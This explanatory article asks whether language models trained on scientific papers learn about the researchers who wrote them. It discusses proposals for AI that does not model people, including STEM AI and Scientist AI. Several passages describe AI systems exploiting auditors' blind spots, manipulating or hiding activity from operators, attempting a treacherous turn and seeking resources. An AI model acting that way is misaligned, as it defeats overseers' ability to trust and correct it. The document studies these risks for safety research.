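# Testing scientific AI models for learned knowledge of researchers

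## Literature-trained models and how their knowledge is measured

A literature-trained model is an AI model trained wholly or mainly on scientific papers or records extracted from them. Most are language models, built much like the systems behind chat assistants but trained on journals and preprints instead of web pages, novels and forum posts. Scientists use them to sort and search the literature and, more recently, to predict the results of experiments.

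Scientific papers contain some information about the people who write them, such as their institutions, competition for grants and disagreements, so a model trained on papers might learn about scientists as well as science. Some people in AI safety would like a scientific AI that knows little about people, because a system that cannot predict how people think and act would be worse at deceiving or manipulating them. They hope it could still do useful science.

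Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a small language model only on neuroscience papers in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*. The model used the GPT-2 design, which OpenAI published in 2019, and had 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its training corpus contained 1.3 billion tokens, or word fragments. On BrainBench, a test of predicting the results of neuroscience experiments, it scored 63%, compared with 63.4% for human experts.

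### Next-token prediction and perplexity

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The neuroscience GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary being next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The neuroscience GPT-2's only training was five passes through its corpus.

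The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token in turn. Probabilities are at most 1, so the sum is zero or negative, and a value nearer zero means better prediction. Long texts get worse log-likelihoods simply because they have more tokens. Perplexity corrects for length by taking the average, and then undoes the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(X)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

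Here X is a text of t tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.83. Roughly, the model was as uncertain at each step as if choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1, and spreading the probability evenly over the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives a perplexity of 50,257.

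### Representations, base models and chat models

The model processes tokens through a stack of layers to produce output probabilities. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer then revises that list based on the tokens before it. The 124-million-parameter GPT-2 has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token. After a few layers, the numbers for "cell" in a paper about the retina will differ from those for "cell" in a paper about batteries. The numbers at a given layer are called a representation. Representations can contain information that never appears in the model's output, and researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one chosen property from the numbers.

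A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict the next token. It continues text, so it answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation. Developers make a chat model by training a base model further on instructions and conversations. This extra training matters for any test of what a model learns from papers, because it contains many examples of people making requests and reacting to the responses.

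Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) found that chat and instruction tuning can also lower models' scores on BrainBench, the benchmark they introduced in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. TinyLlama, a general model with 1.1 billion parameters, got 70.5% as a base model and 65.5% as a chat model. The neuroscience GPT-2 is a base model, so asking it to assess a rival laboratory is of little use, and a tester has to work from its probabilities or representations.

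### Kinds of scientific model

The cleanest evidence comes from models trained from scratch (with random initial parameters) on papers, because anything they have learned about people came from those papers. These models include the neuroscience GPT-2 and SciBERT, a 2019 model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Investigating the originality of scientific papers across time and domain* (2025) explains that SciBERT shares the architecture of Google's BERT but was trained on scientific papers instead of books and Wikipedia. *SciLaD* (2025) describes a dataset and a similar 12-layer model trained from random weights. SciBERT and the SciLaD model learn by filling in hidden words, with the text on both sides visible, so the perplexity formula above does not apply to them directly, but probes do. Gupta (2026) trained a next-token model of 1.36 billion parameters on the raw source files of arXiv preprints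 in mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics. The largest model in this family is still Meta's Galactica, from 2022, which has up to 120 billion parameters and was trained mostly on papers.

Other scientific models, such as BrainGPT, are general models trained further on papers. Luo and colleagues made BrainGPT from Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, by adding about 629 million new weights and training only those on the neuroscience corpus. This raised the model's BrainBench score by 3%. Building a good scientific model this way takes little compute, but the result is nearly useless for testing what a model learns about researchers from papers, because Mistral's training data already included a great deal of general text. If BrainGPT recognised a famous neuroscientist, we couldn't tell whether it had learned to do so from the journals or from the web.

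The remaining kind of model is trained on strings of symbols that stand for molecules, proteins or DNA, with no prose. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, list molecular generation and protein design among the tasks that the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2, does well. A string of amino acids contains no researchers' names, although people chose which proteins to sequence. A model trained on strings from published papers still counts as literature-trained.

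All of these are in use in 2026. Language models trained only on papers tend to be small and are used as research instruments or as components of literature tools. Gupta, for example, trained on two graphics processors. Scientists who want an assistant mostly use general chat models, whose training data include papers along with many other kinds of text. Much of the evidence about AI models' knowledge of researchers comes from these general models and does not necessarily apply to a model trained only on papers.

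### How BrainBench scores a model

BrainBench has 200 cases, each built from an abstract that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. A neuroscientist wrote a second version of each abstract, changing the result but leaving the background and methods alone. For example, "decreases" might become "increases", or two brain regions might swap roles. The altered abstract had to stay coherent, so that identifying it would take some understanding of how the brain works and not just a search for contradictions. The test-taker has to pick the original, and guessing gets 50% on average.

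To test a model, the scorer feeds in each version separately, after the same opening line about being a neuroscientist, and computes its perplexity. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. In an example from Luo, Ramscar and Love, the original abstract has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered one 2.173, so the model chooses correctly, and the gap of 0.714 is used as a measure of its confidence. The method works on a base model because it does not require an answer in words. It does require access to the model's probabilities, which companies often do not provide.

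| Test-taker | Training text | BrainBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | neuroscience only | 63% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | web text, then neuroscience | 63.5% |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | neuroscience only | 72% |
| 15 larger language models, average | mostly general | 81.4% |
| 171 human experts, average | – | 63.4% |

The near-tie between the smallest model and the experts deserves less weight than it usually gets. The model answered 126 of 200 cases correctly, or 63%, with a sampling error of about 3.4 percentage points either way. This is clearly better than guessing, but the model came within half a point of the experts partly by luck. The experts, mostly doctoral students, postdocs and faculty, each judged only nine cases. Those who rated their own expertise highest for a given case did somewhat better, at 66.2%.

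Still, the small model did learn some neuroscience. Its training papers date from 2002 to 2022 and the test abstracts from 2023, so it cannot have memorised the answers. Its score also dropped when Luo and colleagues showed it only the sentences with the altered results, without the background and methods, which suggests that it was using the whole abstract.

The tokenizer also mattered. Training from scratch worked less well with GPT-2's original tokenizer, whose vocabulary comes from web text. The model reached 63% only after the team built a new tokenizer from the neuroscience corpus, which raised the share of vocabulary associated with neuroscience from 12.0% to 25.4%. Neither the training text nor the vocabulary of the version that matched the experts comes from the web, which also helps anyone studying what models learn from papers.

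Luo, Ramscar and Love then retrained the models on the same corpus with every text reversed letter by letter. The backward models did as well on BrainBench as the forward ones, even though their perplexities were consistently higher. BrainBench scores depend on the gap between two perplexities, so a model can do well even when both are high. The difficulty of a case for the models correlated only weakly with its difficulty for human experts, at 0.13 for forward models and 0.05 for backward ones. The correlation between one model and another averaged 0.69.

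Luo and colleagues take their reversal experiment as a warning against inferring human-like processing from a good score. That seems right, and it means that expert-level prediction of results is not evidence that a model thinks about science or scientists as an expert does. But the experiment also shows how indiscriminate this kind of learning is. A model that can find patterns in backward text will probably find other patterns, some of which may come from the writers' habits.

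### What the neuroscience corpus contained

How much the neuroscience GPT-2 could have learned about researchers depends on which parts of the papers it saw. Luo, Sun and Love reused a corpus collected by the BrainBench team, which holds 332,807 abstracts and 123,085 full articles from 100 journals. The BrainBench team left out figures and tables, and its description of the data does not mention author lists, affiliations, acknowledgements or references.

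The software they used gives some indirect evidence. They downloaded the full articles with NeuroQuery's *pubget*, a tool that collects open-access papers from PubMed Central. It puts the title, keywords, abstract and body of each article in one file and author names in another, and its documentation lists no field for affiliations. *Mining the neuroimaging literature*, the paper that presents the tool, likewise describes authors as metadata that the program extracts separately from the text.

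According to the National Library of Medicine's *Back Matter* page, an article in the archive's file format has a front part for metadata, a body, and a back part for material such as acknowledgements and the reference list. If the team trained on the standard text file, the full articles most likely lacked author lists and affiliations, and probably lacked acknowledgements and reference lists too. That would remove considerable information about researchers' connections. For example, a sample acknowledgement from the National Library of Medicine thanks named colleagues for a purified protein, antibodies and bacterial strains.

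It is less clear whether the training text for the abstracts included authors and affiliations. The abstracts came from PubMed by a different route, and PubMed records list both next to the abstract, so it depends on which fields the team kept. The training data are public, so a search through the files would answer the question.

Stripped articles still contain identifying details. The body of a neuroscience paper often cites earlier work by surname and year, names the university whose ethics committee approved the study, and gives the scanner's location. Neuroscience is also partly the study of people, and the journal list includes *Nature Human Behaviour* and *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*, so the training text covered a good deal about how humans judge, remember and respond to each other. This literature-trained model is therefore a poor example of an AI that knows little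 about people, whether or not it picked up anything about particular researchers.

### Measuring information in bits

BrainBench has no questions about who did the work. To say how much a text, or a representation, reveals about its author, researchers need a different unit, and the usual one is mutual information: how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an author A and a text T,

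$$I(A;T)=H(A)-H(A\mid T)$$

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the author beforehand and H(A | T) is the average uncertainty left after reading the text. With N equally likely candidates the uncertainty is log₂ N bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions, each splitting the field in half, that it would take to find the right one.

Suppose a paper could be by any of 2,000 authors, all equally likely. Identifying the author takes log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits of information. If a typical text narrows the field to 20 equally likely candidates, about 4.3 bits of uncertainty remain, so the text has provided about 6.6 bits. The most a text could provide is the full 11 bits, which would identify the author with certainty.

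Mutual information is symmetric, so an author's name provides as much information about a text, on average, as the text provides about the name. This limits what perplexity can reveal. Suppose a model's probabilities are accurate and a 300-token abstract was written by one of 2,000 authors. Giving the model the author's name can save at most 11 bits on average, or less than 0.04 bits per token, which would lower a perplexity of 10 to about 9.75. Perplexity would therefore hardly change even if the model could identify every author from their prose.

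## The argument for scientific AI that does not model people

The argument for keeping an AI ignorant of people comes mainly from a short essay, *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Ramana Kumar, who worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote it with Scott Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, and does not discuss models trained on scientific literature. Kumar and Garrabrant ran no experiments, and they say they don't intend their arguments to be decisive.

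A human model is whatever in an AI system lets it predict how people think, judge or act. Developers sometimes build one on purpose, for example by training a network to predict whether people will approve of an outcome. A system might also pick one up as a by-product of learning to predict text. A human-free scientific AI would do science with little or no human model.

### Independent audits

Suppose a city asks an AGI to design its mass transit system. The developers think they have probably dealt with the safety problems but aren't certain, so they run the AGI in a sandbox, first on data from a made-up city and then on data from stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Should the developers go ahead with the real city?

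A design can look good to the people checking it without being good. Kumar and Garrabrant think the risk of this depends a good deal on whether the system that produced the design models people. If the system has information about transit but none about its auditors, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good. If it also has information about what auditors approve of, it may have found a bad design that they will like.

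Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of the system's designs are good and the auditors approve 90% of the good ones. The probability that an approved design is good is

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{approved})=\frac{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{good})\,P(\text{good})}{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{good})\,P(\text{good})+P(\text{approved}\mid\text{bad})\,P(\text{bad})}$$

If the auditors approve only 10% of the bad designs, the probability that an approved design is good is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If the system has learned which flaws the auditors overlook, and they approve 80% of the bad designs, the probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. Half the designs were good to begin with, so the city has learned almost nothing from the audit.

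Kumar and Garrabrant express the problem as mutual information: a human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement that audits them. This needs a qualification. A competent designer and a competent auditor both know what makes transit work, so they share information even if neither knows anything about the other. The worrying part is what they share beyond that:

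$$I(S;A\mid F)$$

Here S is the system's output, A is how the auditors judge, and F is the facts about good transit. Garrabrant later said he had never meant plain mutual information to be the actual test, and that the right concept might not exist yet.

Leaving out the human model doesn't completely remove the bias towards designs that merely look good. If the auditors find a flaw, the developers will revise the system until a design passes, and some designs will pass because the auditors missed something. This is outer-loop optimisation, because the selection happens outside the system, through the people revising it. In-loop optimisation happens inside the system while it searches for an output. Developers who reject nine versions and accept the tenth have selected one design out of ten. A system with a model of its auditors could score millions of designs against that model before anyone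 saw one, so the bias would be much stronger. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the course material, and whose marks become a worse measure of what they know as they get better at exams.

Most auditors of a scientific AI would be scientists, which makes journal articles an awkward choice of training data. Nearly all journal articles passed peer review, so they include many examples of work that convinced reviewers and very few of work that didn't. A model trained on them might learn what scientists like its auditors find convincing, along with what is true.

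### Bugs, manipulation and unexpected agents

Developers with a sound theory of safe AI could still implement it wrongly, so they would want systems close to their intended design to be safe too. Suppose a bug turns a system meant for one limited task into one that maximises something without limit. Kumar and Garrabrant would rather it maximised something abstract, such as solving puzzles, than something closely connected to what people care about. In their toy example, a system has learned what people value, and a sign error makes it work to minimise that.

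While OpenAI was training GPT-2, a general language model, on human ratings, a code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a second term, and the model kept writing fluent text. OpenAI had told its raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished. A model not trained on such ratings could not have failed in this way.

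Manipulation depends more directly on models of humans. A system that hides its activity from its operators, or persuades them to do something, has to anticipate which mistakes they will make and how they will react. Kumar and Garrabrant add that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change to a system that models humans could produce one that manipulates them.

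Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that modelling people could produce unexpected agents. People pursue goals, so a system that predicts them well may end up with internal parts that pursue goals too. Both think human modelling raises this risk only slightly, so it adds little to the argument. "Mind crime", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating a simulated being that can suffer, is a reason to avoid simulating people in detail, but it also adds little here because it has little to do with whether anyone can trust the system's science.

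### STEM AI

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine what goes on inside a model, to make sure that it wasn't modeling anything outside those problems. A probe is a simple transparency tool.

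The plan needs these tools because restricting the training problems isn't enough. Hubinger expects the best possible STEM AI would probably be dangerous, since some subgoals, such as gathering resources, help with almost any goal and would put the system at odds with people. He hopes developers can stop a real model from becoming dangerous in this way by keeping its thinking inside the sandbox.

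Even a model that passed a perfect sandbox check and considered only its own problems might, in solving them, create another model that considered the outside world. Hubinger therefore wants developers to enforce a further condition, that the model either does no internal searching for ways to achieve an objective or does only "myopic" searching, picking outputs by a fixed standard and ignoring their consequences. He thinks both conditions may be easier to enforce in a model that doesn't model people, because modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become one.

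A model trained on scientific literature would have trouble meeting this standard, because Hubinger specified abstract problems and journal articles are very different from those. If the model considered a paper's authors when predicting its results, it would already be reasoning about the world outside the sandbox.

STEM AI could still be extremely valuable. Hubinger mentions protein folding, nanotechnology and cures for major illnesses. But it is the only one of his 11 proposals that can't help with AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want, because that work involves thinking about people. STEM AI might therefore give people the technology to build much more powerful AI without any better idea of how to make it safe. He suggests using it to develop technologies that might help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but doubts whether this would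 work.

### How much human modelling the task requires

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, debated this argument with Garrabrant in February 2021. Shah agreed that a somewhat superhuman system with no knowledge of people would struggle to carry out a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. His main objection was that how much a system models people depends largely on its task, and much less on the source of its training feedback. On this view, a physics system can have fairly little knowledge of people even if people grade its answers, while a marketing system needs such knowledge regardless of who grades it.

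Shah partly conceded the point about feedback during the conversation. Developers can check a predicted protein structure against a measurement, and the result depends very little on people. If they also grade the steps of the system's reasoning, they teach it how people think reasoning should go. Shah guessed that grading the steps might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, though he admitted he had made up the number. For a marketing system, he guessed an increase of about 1%.

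Researchers use papers to report measurements, but also to explain why they chose a method, which objections they expect and how far they trust their results. Learning to predict this text is closer to learning from graded reasoning than to learning from measurements, so a model trained on physics papers probably learns more about people than physics requires.

Developers could keep this information out by training only on results, but they would lose some oversight. The system would have to discover for itself, through something like evolution, how to reason, and might arrive at methods nobody could follow. Garrabrant accepted that this was a real danger, but thought it different enough from the dangers of human modelling that researchers should investigate both approaches.

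Shah has also argued that avoiding human models reduces performance. An AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, so picking out the behaviour that people want takes many bits of information about them. The most useful systems will have the most bits, and a system that knows that much about what people want has a model of people. Developers who avoid human models will therefore build less useful products, and their competitors may not avoid them. Shah thinks the approach matters mainly if one developer has a very large lead, or if governments coordinate unusually well. He considered training with human feedback more than a hundred times as likely to work as avoiding human models.

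He also expected the safety benefit to shrink as systems improved. A sufficiently capable STEM AI with any goals of its own would benefit from more resources, and therefore from knowledge of the outside world, including people. It could learn about them quickly. If a test found no human model in such a system, that result would apply only to the system as it was when tested.

Garrabrant's best reply was about oversight. By 2021 he had decided that human modelling is close to manipulation mainly in that overseers can't easily tell the two apart. He thought that with twenty years of hard work, people might learn to distinguish a superintelligent system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people to help them from one that models them to manipulate them. Shah agreed that the second distinction is harder, but was much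 more optimistic that overseers could draw it.

If Garrabrant is right, the ban has to cover harmless knowledge too. A model that works out which laboratory wrote a paper isn't manipulating anyone, but if developers allow it to think about laboratories, they can no longer treat all thinking about people as a warning sign and must again judge what the thinking is for.

### Leakage

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubts that anyone could enforce such a ban. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), he looked for ways to train an AI to answer questions honestly instead of predicting what a human would say. An AI with no information about humans could not reuse a model of them to make that prediction. But he thinks some information will inevitably leak, because the things people make reveal how they think and which concepts come naturally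 to them. Training an AI to answer people's questions also leaks information, since the questions and accepted answers show how people see the world.

Christiano compares the plan to "security through obscurity", which protects a system by hiding how it works and fails once an attacker figures that out. Here the secret is a fixed set of facts about people, and the potential attacker is an AI that keeps getting better at inference. He accepts that moderate leakage of these facts might be fine, but would prefer methods that work even when the AI has a good model of people.

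Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that human models are hard to avoid entirely. A transit system is for people to use, so it is difficult even to specify the task without modelling them a little, and puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. They also thought that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. By that reasoning, models trained on scientific literature are among the more likely to develop them, and the neuroscience GPT-2, whose training data includes papers on human behaviour, is more likely to do so than a model trained only on physics would be.

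Taken to its limit, the leakage objection would require a model to contain no human information at all. No useful system could meet that standard, because people chose nearly every concept that science uses, with the possible exception of those in fundamental physics. The argument for AI that does not model people requires only that particular kinds of knowledge be missing or too weak to use, and a model can carry many traces of people without being able to fool an auditor. Christiano's point about inference still applies, though, because a more capable model can infer more from the same traces. It is also hard to show that a model lacks a given kind of knowledge, or to say how much would be too much.

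### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, a project led by Yoshua Bengio, is a proposal for a scientific AI that would model people. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system becomes dangerous when it combines intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning the actions open to it. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals, and limit the actions to giving probabilities in answer to questions. The system would learn to explain human behaviour, including deception. They argue that it could do this without becoming an agent, just as it could model anything else. They treat narrow AI, which knows only one domain, as a separate option that reduces the risks of agency without eliminating them.

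*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It describes a Predictor that forecasts other agents' planning and deception and has no stake in the outcome.

The Scientist AI proposal includes a way of preparing training data called contextualization. If a paper claims that a drug works, the Predictor trains on a record that a certain source made this claim, with details such as the author, venue and date, rather than on "the drug works" as a fact. The Predictor treats whether the drug works as a separate, unobserved question and assigns it a probability. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, describes this as learning from human text by explaining it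 instead of imitating it. Scientist AI would thus receive information about authors on purpose, and learning whose claims tend to hold up would presumably improve its predictions.

The other part is consequence invariance: training never rewards the Predictor for what happens in the world after it gives an answer. The safety result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

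$$\nu_t\{Q:Q\text{ is dangerous}\}\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The probability that the Predictor Q is dangerous at training step t is at most R_shell multiplied by C_bad. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when all the Predictors that could exist before training are grouped by their score on the training objective. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C_bad is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. The proof assumes a limit on C_bad, and the paper lists the requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm for it. The argument also does not cover deliberate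 misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that developers build on top of the Predictor.

This argument does not require the AI to be ignorant of people, and ignorance would be a handicap in the first use that LawZero plans. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, reports that Scientist AI will start as a guardrail, which estimates whether another AI system's action could cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. It could hardly do this without knowing a good deal about what harms people. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million.

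If training gave a Scientist AI hidden goals after all, it would already have learned a lot about the people checking it, whereas a human-free system would first have to learn about them. However, evidence that models trained on the literature learn about researchers counts against the human-free plan but not Scientist AI.

### What each premise needs

Knowledge of people can undermine one premise of the argument for human-free AI without affecting the others. For example, a model that recognises a laboratory's writing style may not have learned which errors reviewers miss. The table gives an invented example for each premise, with Scientist AI in the last row for comparison.

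| Premise | What has to be absent | Example of what would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Human audits stay independent | Knowledge of what auditors approve of and which flaws they miss | The model knows which weak statistics reviewers usually let through |
| Bugs do less harm | Knowledge of what people value, in a form that a faulty objective could use | The model has learned a score for how much readers will like an answer |
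| Manipulation is difficult | A psychological model that predicts how people will respond | The model can predict which argument would win over a particular reviewer |
| Agent-like parts are unlikely | Internal simulation of people pursuing goals | The model predicts a rival laboratory's next paper by simulating its planning |
| Overseers can spot forbidden thinking (STEM AI and Garrabrant's reply) | All thinking about people, including the harmless kind | The model considers who wrote a paper while predicting its results |
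| Scientist AI has no stake in outcomes | Goals, and training rewards for the effects of its answers; knowledge of people can stay | The model shades a probability because of what readers will do with it |

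## What counts as representing a person

A model can contain information about a researcher without being able to do anything with it. Before deciding whether a literature-trained model has a human model, a tester has to establish how far the information gets. There are four grades:

- Present: the input carries information about a person.
- Readable: a probe can recover the information from the model's representation.
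- Used: the model's outputs depend on the information.
- Predictive: the model can use the information to predict what that person, or people in general, would do in a new situation.

Each grade can hold without the next. Suppose an invented neuroscientist, Ito, always types two spaces after a full stop. Ito's papers then carry information about who wrote them, but if the tokenizer turns two spaces into one, that information never reaches the model and no probe can find it.

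Ito's papers also name the university whose ethics committee approved the work. A probe might identify the papers from the model's representation of that university, even if the model doesn't use this information to predict experimental results. In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), a probe could read from a general language model's activity whether a statement was coherent, but the paper warns that such a property may be correlated with the model's decision without helping to cause it. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain scans. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* argues that they often measure what an experimenter can read from a signal, when they should ask how the rest of the brain uses it.

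Suppose Ito usually tests 12 mice, and the model predicts a small sample whenever it identifies a paper as Ito's. Its outputs depend on the author. But if it still predicts 12 mice when told that Ito's new funder requires 40, it has learned only Ito's habit and cannot predict what Ito would do in a new situation.

The grades are not strictly nested. A model could predict how reviewers in general will react to a paper that carries no information about its author. A model's outputs could also depend on information in a form that a particular probe misses.

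### The data-processing inequality

There is a limit on how much a representation can hold. Call the author A, the text T and the representation R. If the model's weights (its parameters) are fixed and the text is its only input, the author can affect the representation only through the text. It follows that

$$I(A;R)\le I(A;T)$$

This is the data-processing inequality: the representation holds no more information about the author than the text does. The proof splits the information that T and R jointly provide about A in two ways:

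$$I(A;T)+I(A;R\mid T)=I(A;R)+I(A;T\mid R)$$

The model computes R from T, so someone who already has T learns nothing more about the author from R, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(A;R) cannot exceed I(A;T). *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to successive layers, each of which can keep or lose information from the one before but cannot add any.

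If a text narrows the field to 20 equally likely authors, no probe can identify the right one more than 5% of the time on average, however large the model. If a probe does much better on a large test, either the estimate of 20 is wrong or the probe is using other information, perhaps a byline left in by mistake.

Processing can still make information easier to use. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that the representations of BERT, a general language model, contain the same information as the original sentence but are much more useful in practice. Similarly, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that the signals leaving the retina contain an object's identity, but a simple decoder cannot extract it until the brain has processed them further.

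Showing that an author's identity is "readable" from a model's representation means little unless the tester limits the probe. As *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) observes, if every input has its own distinct representation, anything someone could extract from the input they could also extract from the representation. A powerful enough probe could therefore identify the author even if the model had not. To limit the probe, testers often use a linear one, which only multiplies the numbers in the representation by fixed weights and adds them up.

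The inequality also takes the model's weights as given, and the weights contain knowledge from training. Suppose a text mentions Ito by name but gives no affiliation, and as far as the tester knows, Ito is equally likely to work at any of eight universities. The text alone tells the tester nothing about which one. A model that saw Ito's affiliation in training could produce a representation that settles the matter, which is worth three bits. If U is the university and W the weights, the limit is now

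$$I(U;R)\le I(U;T,W)$$

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) derives a related limit on what a model can recover from a written description of some data, assuming that whatever the model adds is independent of the data. That assumption fails for a model trained on Ito's papers, because its weights contain information about Ito. Deleting the affiliation from a test paper removes it from the input but not from the model's weights.

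### When information amounts to representation

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought of information as objective. Fingerprints on a gun carry information about who handled it whether or not anyone examines them. Under the strict standard in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983), a signal carries the information that Ito wrote a paper only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that Ito wrote it is 1. A text that narrows the field to 20 people carries only the information that one of the 20 wrote it. Mutual information is less strict, since narrowing the field is enough to raise it.

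Dretske holds that having a belief takes more than carrying information, because a belief can be false and information cannot. Recognition also takes more than carrying information. To recognise the letter A, a computer has to discard its size, colour and orientation, and a computer that only passed along what it received would recognise nothing. By this standard, a model that copies a byline from layer to layer has not recognised the author. A model that enters the same internal state for Ito's papers on sleep and on pain more plausibly recognises Ito.

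William Ramsey complains in *Representation Reconsidered* that scientists increasingly use "representation" to mean little more than an inner state or one with causal effects. He thinks a representation has to do a particular kind of job. Driftwood on an empty beach might happen to form a map of the way to a lake, but it represents nothing until someone uses it as a map. Similarly, a tester who can read authors' names from a model's internal states with a probe still has to show that the model uses that information.

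Many philosophers also require that a representation can be wrong. Suppose an internal state occurs when a model processes Ito's papers, and occasionally when it processes a paper by Ito's student. We would like to call the second case a mistake. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "Ito or Ito's student" and is never wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

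The usual solution is to consider what the state is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Dretske later held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and a thing can fail to perform its function. Ruth Millikan looks at how the signal's receivers respond. A beaver's tail splash represents danger because other beavers respond by diving for cover, which helps them only if there is danger. AI models did not evolve, but *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points to Nicholas Shea's account, in which functions need not come from evolution. A language model's functions would most obviously come from training.

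Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into three criteria, each with a test. A state has to carry information about a property, which a successful probe can show. The system has to use that information, so removing only that information should make the output worse. The state should also be able to misrepresent the property, and correcting the state when it does should improve the output.

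Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the last criterion. A map of Toronto that is correct only about the highways still works for a driver who stays on them, and a driver who holds a correct map the wrong way round will reliably fail. A representation's accuracy therefore does not by itself explain success or failure. Yetman instead requires that the system can use the information, that using it makes some behaviour robust to small changes in circumstances, and that the state helps cause that behaviour.

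Yetman is probably right that misrepresentation should not be a requirement, but mistakes are good evidence of what a state represents. If the model misclassifies the student's paper as one of Ito's and wrongly predicts 12 mice, the state is more closely tied to Ito than to the sample size in that paper.

Baker and colleagues describe three levels (information, usable information and information in use) rather than choosing one definition, and argue that each suits different research. This approach also suits the safety argument, because its premises concern what a model can do with its knowledge. The predictive grade comes closest to a human model.

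### Author, institution, incentive and dispute

A paper can reveal who wrote it, where they worked, what rewards or penalties influenced them, and whom they disagreed with. For each of these, a model might represent a fact about a particular case, a regularity across cases, or a cause. If the cause changed, a model that represents only the regularity would still predict the usual pattern, while a model that represents the cause could predict the new outcome. The examples in the table are invented.

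| Target | Fact | Regularity | Causal understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Ito wrote a certain paper on sleep | Ito's experiments usually have small samples | Ito uses few mice because they are expensive, and would use more if the price fell |
| Institution | Ito works at Northern University | Papers from Northern usually use the same scanner | Northern's researchers use the scanner they have, and would switch if the university replaced it |
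| Incentive | Northern promotes researchers partly on their number of papers | Northern's researchers split large studies into several papers | They would split fewer studies if promotion depended on a researcher's best three papers |
| Dispute | Ito and Brandt disagree about whether sleep strengthens memory | Papers that praise Ito's work tend to criticise Brandt's | They trust different memory tests, so a result from Brandt's preferred test is more likely to change Brandt's mind |

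### Hard cases

A spreadsheet of names and affiliations contains readable facts about institutions, and a program that looks up names uses them. The program returns nothing for a person who isn't listed. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes a model knowing something from us learning it by consulting the model, and a spreadsheet only lets us learn things by consulting it.

A language model that had memorised the spreadsheet would be no better, so the test is whether it can handle cases it hasn't seen. Yetman's example, Othello-GPT, was trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello. Even when its training data left out a quarter of the possible game sequences, 99.98% of its moves in ordinary games were legal, and it could hardly have managed that by looking up stored sequences. Similarly, a model that inferred a new author's likely university from the scanner and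 the co-authors would have learned a regularity about institutions.

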